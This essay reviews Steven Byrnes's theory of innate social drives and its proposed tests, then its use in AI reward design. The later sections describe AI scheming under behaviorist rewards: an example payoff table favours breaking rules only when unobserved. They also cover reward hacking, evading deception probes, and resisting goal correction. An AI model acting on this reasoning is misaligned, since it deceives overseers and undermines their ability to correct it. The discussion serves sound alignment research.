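Most of the facts that Byrnes explains were already familiar, so his explanations are more convincing when he didn't have to add anything to fit them. His compassion circuit also produces a wish for approval without any extra parts. This counts in its favor, but less than it would if he hadn't been looking for the source of that wish all along. By contrast, to explain pity for an enemy, he added the assumption that the friend–enemy parameter can flip within a second or two, which nothing in the original circuit required.

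Bayes' rule shows what this kind of flexibility costs. To compare a theory with a rival after an experiment, you update the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result under the theory ÷ chance under the rival)

Suppose the theory and its rival start out equally likely, and the actual result had a 90 percent chance under the rival. If the theory is flexible enough to give every result a 50 percent chance, the odds become 0.5/0.9, or 9 to 5 against it. The result hasn't refuted the theory, but the theory is now less likely than its rival because it made no definite prediction.

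Two of Byrnes's exchanges with readers show the difference. In one, a reader imagined a spider landing on an old exercise bike in a basement. If short-term predictors learn from whatever you are attending to, the reader objected, you should become afraid of exercise bikes, which seemed wrong. Byrnes answered that you do become slightly afraid of them, perhaps too slightly to notice. The fear should be stronger with the same bike in the same basement, and if spiders jumped out of five bikes in five different places, you would notice it around exercise bikes anywhere. This answer adds no new parts to the proposal, and an experimenter could test it with something milder than spiders.

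In the other exchange, a reader suggested that people who saw no faces for months should lose their empathy, because nothing would keep their predictors accurate. Byrnes replied that his theory doesn't firmly predict this, since nobody knows how fast the brain's concepts drift. He may well be right, but then such an experiment can't support the theory either.

### Four proposed experiments

The reader of *Social drives 1* who said that Byrnes was adding parts to his model found each of his answers sensible, but couldn't tell whether they came from one consistent model or were just plausible suggestions. The reader then proposed some tests:

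| Question | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Can you admire and condemn a rival at the same moment? | Record the cheek and brow muscles while prompts switch between the rival's good and bad sides | Smiling and frowning muscles take turns, with little overlap |
| Is envy a blocked craving? | Deny people a reward because of someone's choice, bad luck or a general shortage | Frustration every time, but hostility only when someone chose |
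| What drives private guilt? | Make discovery either unlikely or impossible, and let people appease the victim or not | More repair if discovery or appeasement is possible; more self-punishment if appeasement is blocked |
| What causes stage fright? | Have audience members wear masks, look away, clap or whisper | More fear when the speaker scans more faces and more people are looking |

Byrnes was "a lot more skeptical" that such experiments were worth the time. He thought any result would be easy to explain.

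The muscle recordings illustrate his worry. A participant who reads that a rival is brave might be remembering something embarrassing from middle school instead of thinking about bravery. If the smiling and frowning muscles became active together, the friend and enemy signals might really coincide, or they might alternate too fast for the recording to separate them. The participant might also be making a third expression that happens to look like a mixture of a smile and a frown.

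For guilt, he restated the experiment as a child breaking another child's toy. The toy is either fixable or not, and the child is either on camera or one of fifty unwatched guests at a party. He agreed that a child on camera would probably be the most likely to fix the toy if it was fixable, and the most likely to make a show of remorse if it wasn't. But he doubted that this would convince a skeptic of any particular theory.

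His version is weaker than the reader's because it has no case where discovery is impossible, which is where fear of disapproval and a penalty for breaking norms differ most. It also measures repair in a situation where repair can't happen. An experimenter could instead count how much pocket money the child secretly leaves for the toy's owner, which the child can do in all four cases.

Byrnes's answer about stage fright is less convincing. If frightened speakers looked at the audience more, he could say that eye contact causes the fear, and if they looked less, he could say that they were avoiding eye contact. That is a good objection to a study that only observes speakers, but the reader had proposed changing the audience. If speakers are randomly assigned to face a masked audience, their own habits can't explain a difference between the groups. The experiment would still leave open whether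 fear of an audience is innate or learned.

Byrnes suggested checking whether arousal jumps at the moment of eye contact, and jumps further in people with stage fright. The timing would be tricky because activity in the locus coeruleus, a cluster of only about 30,000 neurons in humans that he thinks controls arousal, can rise and fall within half a second. According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, pupil size shows changes over about a second, and skin conductance is slower still. He thought the jumps were likely, but their absence would only mildly surprise him and wouldn't change his mind about anything important.

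### What the skepticism costs

Byrnes thinks he is good at telling a principled explanation from a convenient story, "although maybe everybody thinks that about themselves". He says an experiment can only favor one hypothesis over another, and he almost never has two to compare. He finds it hard enough to come up with one that fits neuroscience, evolution, learning algorithms, mental health, culture and everyday life.

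This is a reasonable defense of building the theory before testing it. But if controlled experiments leave too many explanations open, everyday observations must leave at least as many. Much of Byrnes's evidence comes from such observations, like his son's pride in his Zelda discoveries. He can't consistently count these stories in his favor while dismissing experiments on the same behavior. His best reply is that many weak clues from different fields can add up, which is true if he chose the program before looking at most of the clues.

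Byrnes's account also has more rivals than he suggests. Heyes explains norms without a special drive, Millidge explains empathy without a special circuit, and comparison is an alternative to craving as an explanation of envy. None of these explanations describes the brain in as much detail as Byrnes's does, but each makes some different predictions about behavior.

An experiment could also test a step in Byrnes's scheme that rival theories don't need: noticing a person makes your attention to your own body lapse for a fraction of a second. If so, people should be worse at detecting a faint warmth on the skin just after seeing a face, but not much worse at detecting a faint sound. An equally striking picture of a spider shouldn't have this effect. A positive result would be hard for most other theories to explain, but a negative one would be weak evidence against the scheme, because Byrnes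 could say that the lapse was too short to matter.

### Looking for the circuits

Byrnes expects better evidence from studying neurons. Even for laughter, his simplest case, he can't think of a convincing psychology experiment, and he proposes tracing connections in rodents' brains instead.

His plan to find the conspecific flag by tracing the face detector's outputs could produce a long list of candidates. According to the US agency NIH, where Yu and colleagues studied face signals in monkeys, the superior colliculus connects directly to the brain's motor areas, which turn the eyes toward an object or make the animal flinch. Many of the detector's targets may therefore have nothing to do with social life. The flag should also respond to voices and touch, so researchers could first look for places where signals from vision, hearing and touch meet.

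In April 2026, Byrnes renamed the flag the "social attention reflex" because he had come to see it as a quick reaction, like a startle. He had earlier leaned towards placing it in the middle of the hypothalamus, where he would expect a lasting social state. A reflex seems to him more likely to be in the outer part, but he says he is just guessing. His best single guess is still the medial preoptic area.

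For the friend–enemy parameter, researchers would look for two groups of neurons that suppress each other, like the pair Liu and colleagues found for loneliness. But finding such a pair would only show that a rat can't easily be friendly and aggressive at once, which is consistent with many theories. Byrnes's circuit also requires the pair to reverse the reward a rat gets from another rat's pleasure. To test this, researchers could activate the "enemy" neurons in a rat that normally chooses food for both itself and its neighbor. If the rat then gave up some of its own food to keep its neighbor hungry, that would be the first good evidence for the spite half of the circuit.

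A failed search for a particular group of cells might prove less, because, as Byrnes notes, neurons can usually run the same pseudocode in several ways. What he draws as one signal might be two groups of cells, or might not have cells of its own. He can imagine dozens of ways to divide up some calculations and says he doesn't much care which is right. His proposal could therefore still be right if one particular cell group is missing, but it should be rejected if no neurons have the right effects.

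### Why brain scanners miss them

*Book review* notes that textbooks divide the hypothalamus into perhaps a dozen main clusters. Byrnes thinks the whole Steering Subsystem has hundreds of small cell groups. An ordinary brain scan divides the brain into cubes two or three millimeters wide, and a single cube can contain many thousands of neurons from several of these groups.

The scanner measures blood flow, which reflects the combined activity of all the cells in each cube of brain tissue. If the "friend" neurons become more active and neighboring "enemy" neurons less active, the total may barely change. Blood flow also takes several seconds to respond, but the glimpses of feeling in Byrnes's theory last a fraction of a second.

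### Atlases of the hypothalamus

Researchers can now catalog these cells in human tissue, though not in a living person. Tadross and colleagues did this in *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (2025) by measuring gene activity, which helps show a cell's type. Their atlas, HYPOMAP, combines new measurements of 311,964 cell nuclei from eight donors with data on 121,405 nuclei from three other people. An older mouse atlas, also called *HypoMap*, covers 384,925 cells.

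Tadross and colleagues also compared human and mouse cells, looking for differences that matter for obesity. Byrnes suggests using their method on cells involved in social behavior, such as neurons that make or detect oxytocin and neurons that studies have linked to parenting, aggression or loneliness. He calls this "fishing" and isn't sure what anyone would find.

A catalog of human cell types could show whether people have cells like the isolation neurons that Liu and colleagues found in mice. If people don't have them, the mouse circuit is a poor guide to human loneliness. But finding similar cells wouldn't show that they do the same job in people, because the catalog doesn't record what cells do.

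The catalogs also need information about connections. *A spatial and projection-based transcriptomic atlas of paraventricular hypothalamic cell types* (Resch, Li and colleagues, 2025) links cell types in the paraventricular hypothalamus to the places those cells connect to. This part of the hypothalamus contains many of the neurons that make oxytocin.

### Mapping every connection

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. With a mouse connectome, researchers could trace the outputs of every candidate detector at once and search the whole hypothalamus for groups of neurons that suppress each other.

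Byrnes wrote in 2024 that he had the impression a full mouse connectome was possible "within years, not decades", and he left this unchanged in his May 2026 revision. He thinks even a human connectome might not be too far off with enough funding.

Work on smaller brains suggests that the map would be only a beginning. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had its connectome for decades. Yet The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes the worm for a first attempt at explaining a whole brain, before moving on to young zebrafish, mice and eventually people. Byrnes's own *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* points out that a connectome leaves out a lot, including glial cells, so it isn't enough for copying a brain onto a computer. Testing his circuits requires much less than copying a brain, but researchers would still have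 to turn neurons on and off to learn what each group does.

### Marblestone's case for mapping the steering circuits

Adam Marblestone, who wrote the essay on the "sweet lesson" of neuroscience for Asterisk, wants large projects to map these circuits. He divides the study of learning systems into their architecture, their learning rules and the signals that train them. He thinks that AI researchers have largely mastered the first two but neglected the third, and that neuroscience has most to offer there. Byrnes makes a similar complaint about neuroscience in *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, where he says that many papers study how reward signals change the brain through dopamine, but far fewer study what triggers those signals.

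Marblestone's best evidence that brains compute elaborate rewards comes from animals. A young songbird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory, so the reward depends on what the bird has memorized. These responses are much weaker when the bird sings to a potential mate. Fruit flies, whose brains researchers have mapped completely, have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which connect to different compartments of a learning center. Marblestone takes this as a sign that brains have long trained many separate predictors.

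He also describes a computer model from 2012 by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that learns about hands and gaze from very simple beginnings:

1. An innate detector notices when one thing makes another move.
2. The model learns that the things that do this are usually hands.
3. An innate face detector directs it to people's eyes.
4. It assumes that people tend to look at their hands, and uses this to learn which way they are looking.

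The model shows that crude innate detectors can teach a learner a fairly abstract social concept, but not that babies learn this way.

None of this is evidence for a compassion circuit in particular. Marblestone calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details", but he overstates the evidence when he writes that researchers have found the laughter circuits in tickled rats. Gloveli and colleagues found an area that rats need for play, and Byrnes thinks the neurons that control when laughter happens are elsewhere. Marblestone also cites a 2023 study of mouse cell types by Chen and colleagues. Chen later co-wrote the review that divides the brain into learning and steering parts, so the study and the review shouldn't count as independent support.

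Without a better map, Marblestone says, testing the theory would be "something of a fishing expedition". He expects a proper effort to need new research groups as well as the mapping projects, and to take more than a few years to produce results. He also suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. If two kinds of mouse were alike in most ways but only one sought company, any difference between their circuits would be a good place to start. But the difference might be easy to miss if both species had the same cells and one had stronger connections between them.

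## Building social rewards into AI systems

If a programmer swapped AlphaZero's rewards for winning and losing, the same program would become extremely good at losing. Byrnes (2025) uses this example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* to show how much a few lines of code can change a program's behavior. He expects that somebody will eventually build what he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), an AI that learns much as the brain does and is capable enough to found and run a company.

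Such an AI would need a reward function, the code that computes its reward signals. This code would do the job that the hypothalamus and brainstem do in people. Byrnes says nobody knows which reward function would make the AI care about people, and few researchers are looking for one. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and that the rest is about how to maximize it.

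### Controlled goals or human instincts

Byrnes describes two paths. On the first, "controlled AGI", programmers choose a goal, such as designing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and try to make the AI pursue it. On the second, "social-instinct AGI", programmers work out the innate drives behind human compassion and morality, edit them if necessary, and build them into the AI. They wouldn't know exactly what the AI would come to want, but they would trust it because they understood the process that produced its desires.

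He recommends working on both, since nobody knows whether either will succeed and the methods could be combined. He is somewhat more hopeful about the second because such drives do produce kindness in people, at least sometimes, whereas nature contains no example of a controlled AGI.

David Jilk and three other computational neuroscientists had made a similar proposal in 2017. They argued that it makes sense to use human behavior to reason about the safety of an AI that imitates the brain's computations, though not about the safety of other kinds of AI. They also suggested that drives promoting social interaction might be essential both for the AI's mental development and for making it friendly. The suggestion about mental development is more optimistic than Byrnes's view, because engineers would have to include social drives if an AI needed them to become intelligent. Byrnes expects an AI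 without them to be highly capable and completely callous.

### Why not just raise it well?

Jilk and his colleagues proposed raising an AI in a human family once it had the right drives. Byrnes disagrees with people who hope that the family alone would be enough. He points out that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees kindly, and that in some cases someone lost a limb.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has argued that treating an AI kindly as it develops would not by itself make it kind. When a child grows up kind because its parents were kind, it is responding to them in a way that evolution built in. An AI would respond that way only if its programmers had built in the same response, and if they knew how to do that, they could more easily make it kind regardless of its upbringing.

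Byrnes's example of Ahmed queuing for ice cream shows the same thing on a small scale. An observer with no social drives learns that people can stand there and get ice cream after a few minutes. That helps if the observer wants ice cream, but it doesn't make queuing seem right or cutting in seem wrong. Most people pick up a little of that feeling, especially if they admire Ahmed, and Byrnes attributes it to their innate rewards. An AI without those rewards could understand Ahmed's behavior without picking up any sense of how it should behave itself.

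Upbringing still matters on this account. People with much the same drives have held very different views about slavery, and severe neglect in orphanages has damaged children terribly. Byrnes thinks raising an AI with the right drives in a loving family would probably work, but it might be too slow. He imagines an AI that learns a thousand times faster than a person and could gain 20 years of experience in about a week. If its training included 5,000 hours of live conversation, the conversation alone would take 30 weeks, and a rival company might skip it.

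He suggests that the AI could learn mostly by watching videos, which can run at any speed. The programmers could mark which characters it should admire. But he based this idea on his earlier theory of admiration, most of which he has since withdrawn.

### Lying and getting caught lying

Punishing an AI for lying may not make it honest if the reward function is based only on what the AI says and does. Such a function can punish only lies that are detected, so in practice it punishes the AI for getting caught.

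Byrnes (2025) develops this point in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*. He calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on an agent's outward behavior and the state of the world. A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Almost all rewards that AI researchers use are behaviorist, though some researchers also reward agents for curiosity, and that reward depends on what the agent already knows.

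Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gets 100 chances to break a rule. It gains 1 point each time it gets away with it and loses 5 each time it is caught:

| What the AI learns to do | Supervisors would catch 90 of 100 | Supervisors would catch 99 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Never break the rule | 0 | 0 |
| Always break the rule | −440 | −494 |
| Break it only when nobody will notice | +10 | +1 |

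Better supervision makes concealment less rewarding, but honesty never scores higher. Byrnes concludes that powerful AIs trained this way will eventually scheme, pretending to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control.

A commenter objected that Byrnes assumes the AI has perfect judgment but its supervisors are flawed. In the example, the AI loses 40 points if it thinks 20 chances are safe and only 10 are. It gains only if it is right more than five times in six about which chances are safe, and supervisors with their own AI assistants might be able to keep it from being right that often.

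Byrnes's claim is about what an AI would want to do if it were certain of getting away with it. He grants that good assistants could keep the AI from going very far. He compares it to a small child who enjoys being high up on a climbing frame and says he would like to go to outer space. Adults can easily keep the child out of a rocket, but they would have to follow him everywhere to stop him from ever enjoying being high up.

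Setting traps for the AI has the same limitation. Supervisors can fake an opportunity to escape and punish the AI for taking it. Guards who catch and punish a prisoner several times teach him which escapes fail. But Byrnes points out that the prisoner still wants to leave, and will do so if a riot leaves the front gate open.

Byrnes seems right that behaviorist rewards can't teach an AI to dislike undetected lies. His claim that an AI rewarded for small deceptions would come to want to seize power is less certain. The commenter argued that training rewards what succeeds within a limited time and that a takeover would usually take longer, so Byrnes should say only that this "might happen". Byrnes answered that people plan well beyond anything they have been rewarded for, giving the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. The example shows that long-term plans can arise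 from short experience, but not that harmful ones usually will.

### Rewards taken from the world

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect future AIs to learn mostly from their own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they suggest taking rewards from measurements such as profits, exam results and energy use. A neural network would choose and combine these signals to suit the user. If you asked for help getting fit, the network might reward the AI according to your heart rate, sleep and step count. Your satisfaction would then be used to adjust the combination.

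Byrnes (2025) argued in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that an AI rewarded for a user's fitness could raise its score by forcing the user to exercise, or by taking the user's step counter and attaching it to a paint shaker. An AI rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

Silver had partly anticipated this. He said in an interview that if an AI started to cause people distress, their feedback would shift its rewards towards something else, though he didn't claim to have the full answer. Byrnes objects that an AI can also raise its score by forcing people to give good feedback. He adds that adjusting the mixture of rewards doesn't help if every mixture is dangerous, and calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit".

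Programmers normally fix such problems by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. This works well for a video game boat that drives in circles to collect points. Byrnes thinks it will stop working once an AI can foresee the correction and plan around it, the way a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch.

Byrnes's examples show convincingly that Silver and Sutton's proposal is incomplete. They don't rule out a safe combination of measurements and feedback, and Silver and Sutton offered only a sketch. But Byrnes acknowledges that he hasn't produced a safe reward function either.

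### A planet for a cup of tea

The rewards that Byrnes wants to imitate work differently. In *Reward Function Design*, also from December 2025, he imagines an all-powerful being who offers to give his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of peaceful aliens. He wouldn't press it, even though the aliens are so far away that no signal from them could ever reach him and nobody would ever know what he did.

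An AI with a behaviorist reward would have no reason to refuse, but Byrnes has one because thinking about the aliens' suffering would trigger a real negative reward in his brain, as unpleasant as stubbing his toe. His predictors respond to the thought of a fellow creature but learn only when people are present, so he can think about absent friends for years without learning that absent people don't matter.

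Approval Reward also depends on thoughts. People can feel proud of following a rule even when nobody is watching. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, which centers on Approval Reward, Byrnes (2025) imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever you notice your robot following a rule. He thinks the robot would come to want you to notice it following rules, but would take no pride in following them.

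Whether an AI has Approval Reward would affect how it makes plans. Byrnes thinks that someone who saves for three months to buy a car usually enjoys saving from the start, because they feel proud of the plan, rather than putting up with something unpleasant for a later benefit. If people mostly need this kind of immediate approval to pursue a distant goal, they will tend to avoid plans their friends would find repellent. An AI without Approval Reward would lack this tendency and would choose whatever plan worked best.

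Byrnes also thinks Approval Reward makes people more willing to change. An AI that only wants to cure cancer has a reason to stop anyone from altering that desire, since it would then cure less cancer. People often admire those who can change their minds, so they can want their own values to develop. An AI with this trait should be easier to correct, though its values might also drift in ways its makers wouldn't like.

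### Training on an AI's thoughts

To give an AI a non-behaviorist reward, programmers would have to read some of its thoughts. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activity inside a neural network represents. A simple tool called a probe might give a high score when the network seems to be planning a deception, and the programmers could subtract that score from the reward.

Yudkowsky and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz have both warned against using a probe that detects deceptive thoughts to train an AI. The training would favor honest thoughts, but also deceptive thoughts that the probe can't detect. The programmers could then lose their best way of noticing deception.

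In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes (2026) agrees with them about language models but thinks the brain avoids the most direct form of the problem. It stores beliefs and desires in different places and trains them differently:

1. Beliefs improve by predicting what happens next.
2. Innate circuits read some of these beliefs, for instance that a friend is suffering, and issue a reward signal.
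3. The reward signal changes desires. It doesn't directly change the beliefs that the circuits read.

If believing that your friend Sarah is in pain makes you feel bad, that feeling doesn't directly change the belief. In a language model, however, a single training process usually adjusts the whole model, including whatever the probe measures.

Within days Byrnes added a correction. Suppose an AI already knows two ways to deceive someone, and only one of them sets off the probe. Reward won't create the undetected method, but will reinforce it if the AI happens to try it. People also find indirect ways around their own social rewards. Byrnes thinks many autistic adults learn early to avoid the overwhelming reaction they have when someone is angry with them. They still know that the person is angry, but knowing it no longer triggers the reaction. An AI could likewise understand human suffering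 very well without its sympathy circuit activating.

The separation is therefore a reason to investigate the method further, and Byrnes claims little more than that. A reader suggested imitating the separation in language models by letting the probe's score change only the parts of the network that hold desires. Nobody knows whether such parts exist, or how to create them without making the model less capable.

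Some companies also want to use a model's internals to guide its training. Goodfire's *Intentional design* proposes steering models while they learn. It compares current training to a machine that runs without feedback, because developers train a model, test it, adjust the setup and start again. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz's warning would apply if this steering also taught a model to hide what the tools are meant to detect.

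### Making "self" and "other" overlap

In December 2024, Carauleanu and colleagues proposed self-other overlap fine-tuning for language models, which also works on a model's internal activity. It trains an existing model a little more, so that its activity for a sentence about itself becomes more like its activity for a matching sentence about someone else. They hoped that a model that represents others much as it represents itself would deceive others less.

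Suppose a burglar asks a model which of two rooms contains the jewels. Before the training, the model might name the wrong room. Afterward, it may handle the question as if it were choosing a room for itself, and name the right one. It has become more honest, but it doesn't necessarily care about anyone. It might also have stopped keeping track of what each person knows. A good test would check whether it can still follow a story in which two people believe different things.

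The idea resembles Millidge's account of empathy, so Byrnes's argument about tofu and feta applies to it too. If later training rewarded a model for negotiating against a customer, it would have to distinguish its own interests from the customer's, and the overlap might disappear. Byrnes's circuit instead keeps the knowledge of who is suffering and adds a reward that depends on it.

### What applies to language models

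Language models first learn by predicting human-written text. Byrnes thinks this gives them humanlike behavior without any reward for it, because a model that has learned to predict a considerate reply can produce one. People don't learn this way, since they can predict what someone they despise will do without wanting to do it themselves.

A language model can act as if it had Approval Reward because it imitates people who have it. Researchers disagree about whether this behavior will last as the models become more powerful. Byrnes says he can't judge, partly because he doesn't expect language models to develop into AGI.

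Byrnes's argument about concealment applies more strongly the more a model learns by trial and error. After the first stage of training, developers often train models on human ratings of their answers. He considers this a weak kind of reinforcement learning that mostly makes answers more polite and relevant. Developers also train models on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as code that has to pass a test. He wrote in 2025 that models trained this way had often lied and cheated, and that much more of this training might produce real schemers, though it probably hadn't yet. If he is right about the cause, the risk grows with this training, so the good behavior of earlier models is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

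A reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* thought that reward design already matters for language models, because predicting text gives a model many possible ways to behave and later training selects among them. The reader also pointed out that some developers write a document describing how a model should behave and have a second model score its answers against it. This weakens the claim in *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) that future AIs will be harder to align because programmers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language. But if the second model sees only the answers, the reward is still behaviorist, and the model being trained could learn to deceive the second model if it is clever enough.

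Human instincts may also be the wrong target. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that an AI with alien motives will be harder to predict in new situations, but describes how well current systems already behave in unfamiliar situations as somewhat reassuring. If a mix of strange drives produces that behavior, then safe behavior may not require human drives. This is a fair challenge to the second path, though it depends on much more capable systems continuing to behave well.

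### People have these instincts and still do harm

The European colonists who killed and enslaved Native Americans presumably had Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and their friends often admired them for what they did. Byrnes uses this history to warn about AIs that don't care about people, but it also counts against copying human social rewards into AIs. In his more hopeful example, working adults could take everything their frail parents own, but most don't want to.

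Both examples fit his theory, since sympathy depends on whom people count as friends and approval depends on whom they admire. He admits that human instincts are less reliably kind in practice than they seem in theory. In a reply under *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he said he hoped he hadn't implied that giving an AI Approval Reward was "definitely a great plan".

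Engineers could try to leave out the worst instincts. When Byrnes first proposed this, he thought compassion and schadenfreude probably came from largely separate circuits, so engineers could strengthen one and remove the other. In his later theory, a single circuit produces both, and the friend–enemy parameter determines which. Engineers could prevent that parameter from becoming negative, so that the AI would never enjoy anyone's suffering. But Byrnes also attributes anger at people who break norms to a shift towards "enemy", so the AI might have little inclination to stand up to a bully. It could also still avoid feeling sympathy by not thinking about the victim, or by deciding that the victim was fine.

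Removing envy might have side effects too. Byrnes once worried that a sense of fairness could develop from the same innate reactions as envy, in which case an AI without them might not care about equality. If envy is a frustrated craving, as he now thinks, removing it could also weaken the AI's motivation to pursue anything it didn't yet have.

Even a good design might not survive competition. Byrnes expects some companies to replace generous AIs with more ruthless ones if the ruthless ones make more money.

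### Did evolution succeed with status?

One writer argued that evolution made people care about social status itself. The brain may build its idea of status from physical cues, such as how long others look at you, but people also seek prestige on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. If evolution could direct a learning brain towards something so abstract, perhaps programmers could direct an AI towards human welfare.

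Byrnes doesn't think evolution gave people an innate concept of status. Bob wants to be a movie star, Alice wants to be a classical musician, and Carol wants to sit at the popular table at school. An outsider can say that all three are seeking status, but Bob may not know the word or see any connection between his wish and Carol's. Byrnes thinks the main thing they share is that it feels good to believe other people like them, and that their predictors extend this feeling to people they know only online.

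The two views make different predictions when being liked no longer goes with having status. Byrnes expects that people may become addicted to digital friends who flatter them constantly. Someone who wanted status itself should find such friends worthless, because their praise doesn't raise anyone's standing. If people did become addicted, evolution's success at getting people to pursue status would look more like a coincidence of past conditions. But that also depends on what counts as status, because if the word just means whatever people with Approval Reward tend to pursue, evolution succeeded by definition.

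Even a complete success would be only modestly encouraging. Byrnes thinks social instincts could evolve to respond to other people's feelings because the thought "you are happy" overlaps with "I am happy". The same overlap couldn't make people want as many descendants as possible, and programmers may also want an AI to care about things that aren't feelings, such as leaving people in control.

### Cheap approval

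An AI with Approval Reward might look for flatterers too. It could also threaten people until they praised it, but on Byrnes's theory this shouldn't be very rewarding. The circuit responds to what people seem to feel, and the AI would know they were terrified. This is an advantage over a feedback button, which works the same way no matter who presses it or why.

The AI could get around this by making people really admire it, for instance by drugging them, or by creating millions of simple programs that adored it. A defender of the proposal could answer that the people the AI admires would be appalled, so it would feel ashamed of the plan. Byrnes also notes that many people refuse to try an addictive drug, even though their brains would reward them for taking it, and that some alcoholics take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. An AI might avoid easy praise in the same way. But this protection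 depends on whom the AI admires, and an AI that mostly admired its flatterers wouldn't have it.

### Sympathy for the wrong beings

The programmers would also have to decide what counts as a fellow creature. Most of the faces and voices that set off a child's innate detectors belong to people, but an AI might spend nearly all its time with other AIs. Byrnes mentions that it could feel compassion for them and be indifferent to humans, and that tests before its release might not reveal this.

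If programmers tied an AI's sympathy strictly to human bodies, it might not care about animals, or about a person it knew only through text. Byrnes finds it reassuring that, in his example of the aliens, compassion can extend to faceless creatures that communicate by gurgling. In an AI, the same flexibility could extend compassion to programs that feel nothing, and lead the AI to put their supposed interests ahead of people's.

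Byrnes's readout of Zoe's stress relies on a predictor that learned from your own body, and an AI without a body couldn't train one that way. Yoshida and Man's agents could at least rely on being built alike, but because an AI and a person are not, programmers would need to invent a substitute. They could perhaps train the readout on videos of people, labeled with what those people felt. The labels would come from human judges, who can be fooled.

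### The same circuit in a more capable mind

Byrnes says no AI will resemble people in every way, so a safety argument can't simply point to how people behave. An AI won't grow up with a human body in a human community, and researchers may identify only part of the circuitry. The argument would then have to explain exactly how innate drives and experience combine to produce moral feelings, which he says would take a whole textbook that nobody has written.

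Intelligence is one of the most likely differences between AI systems and humans. Byrnes sees no clear link between intelligence and goodness in people. The mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist William Shockley were both brilliant, but as far as he can tell Noether was kind, and in his opinion Shockley was awful. He wouldn't draw conclusions from such cases about a mind with ten times as many neurons as a human brain.

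Byrnes's theory suggests some ways the circuit might fail. A cleverer mind could be better at finding excuses not to feel sympathy, and might be able to edit its own reward function. It would also have less practical need for social drives. Byrnes thinks people need an innate wish to be liked partly because they plan poorly, but a good enough planner could pretend to care only when it helped. Competition between AIs might therefore favor those without social drives, even if the drives worked perfectly in those that had them.

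One of Byrnes's readers also worried that two people with the same drives can reach very different conclusions about the ideal future, and that the differences may grow as they think longer. An AI that started with ordinary human compassion and reasoned far beyond any human philosopher might sincerely want a future that most people would hate.
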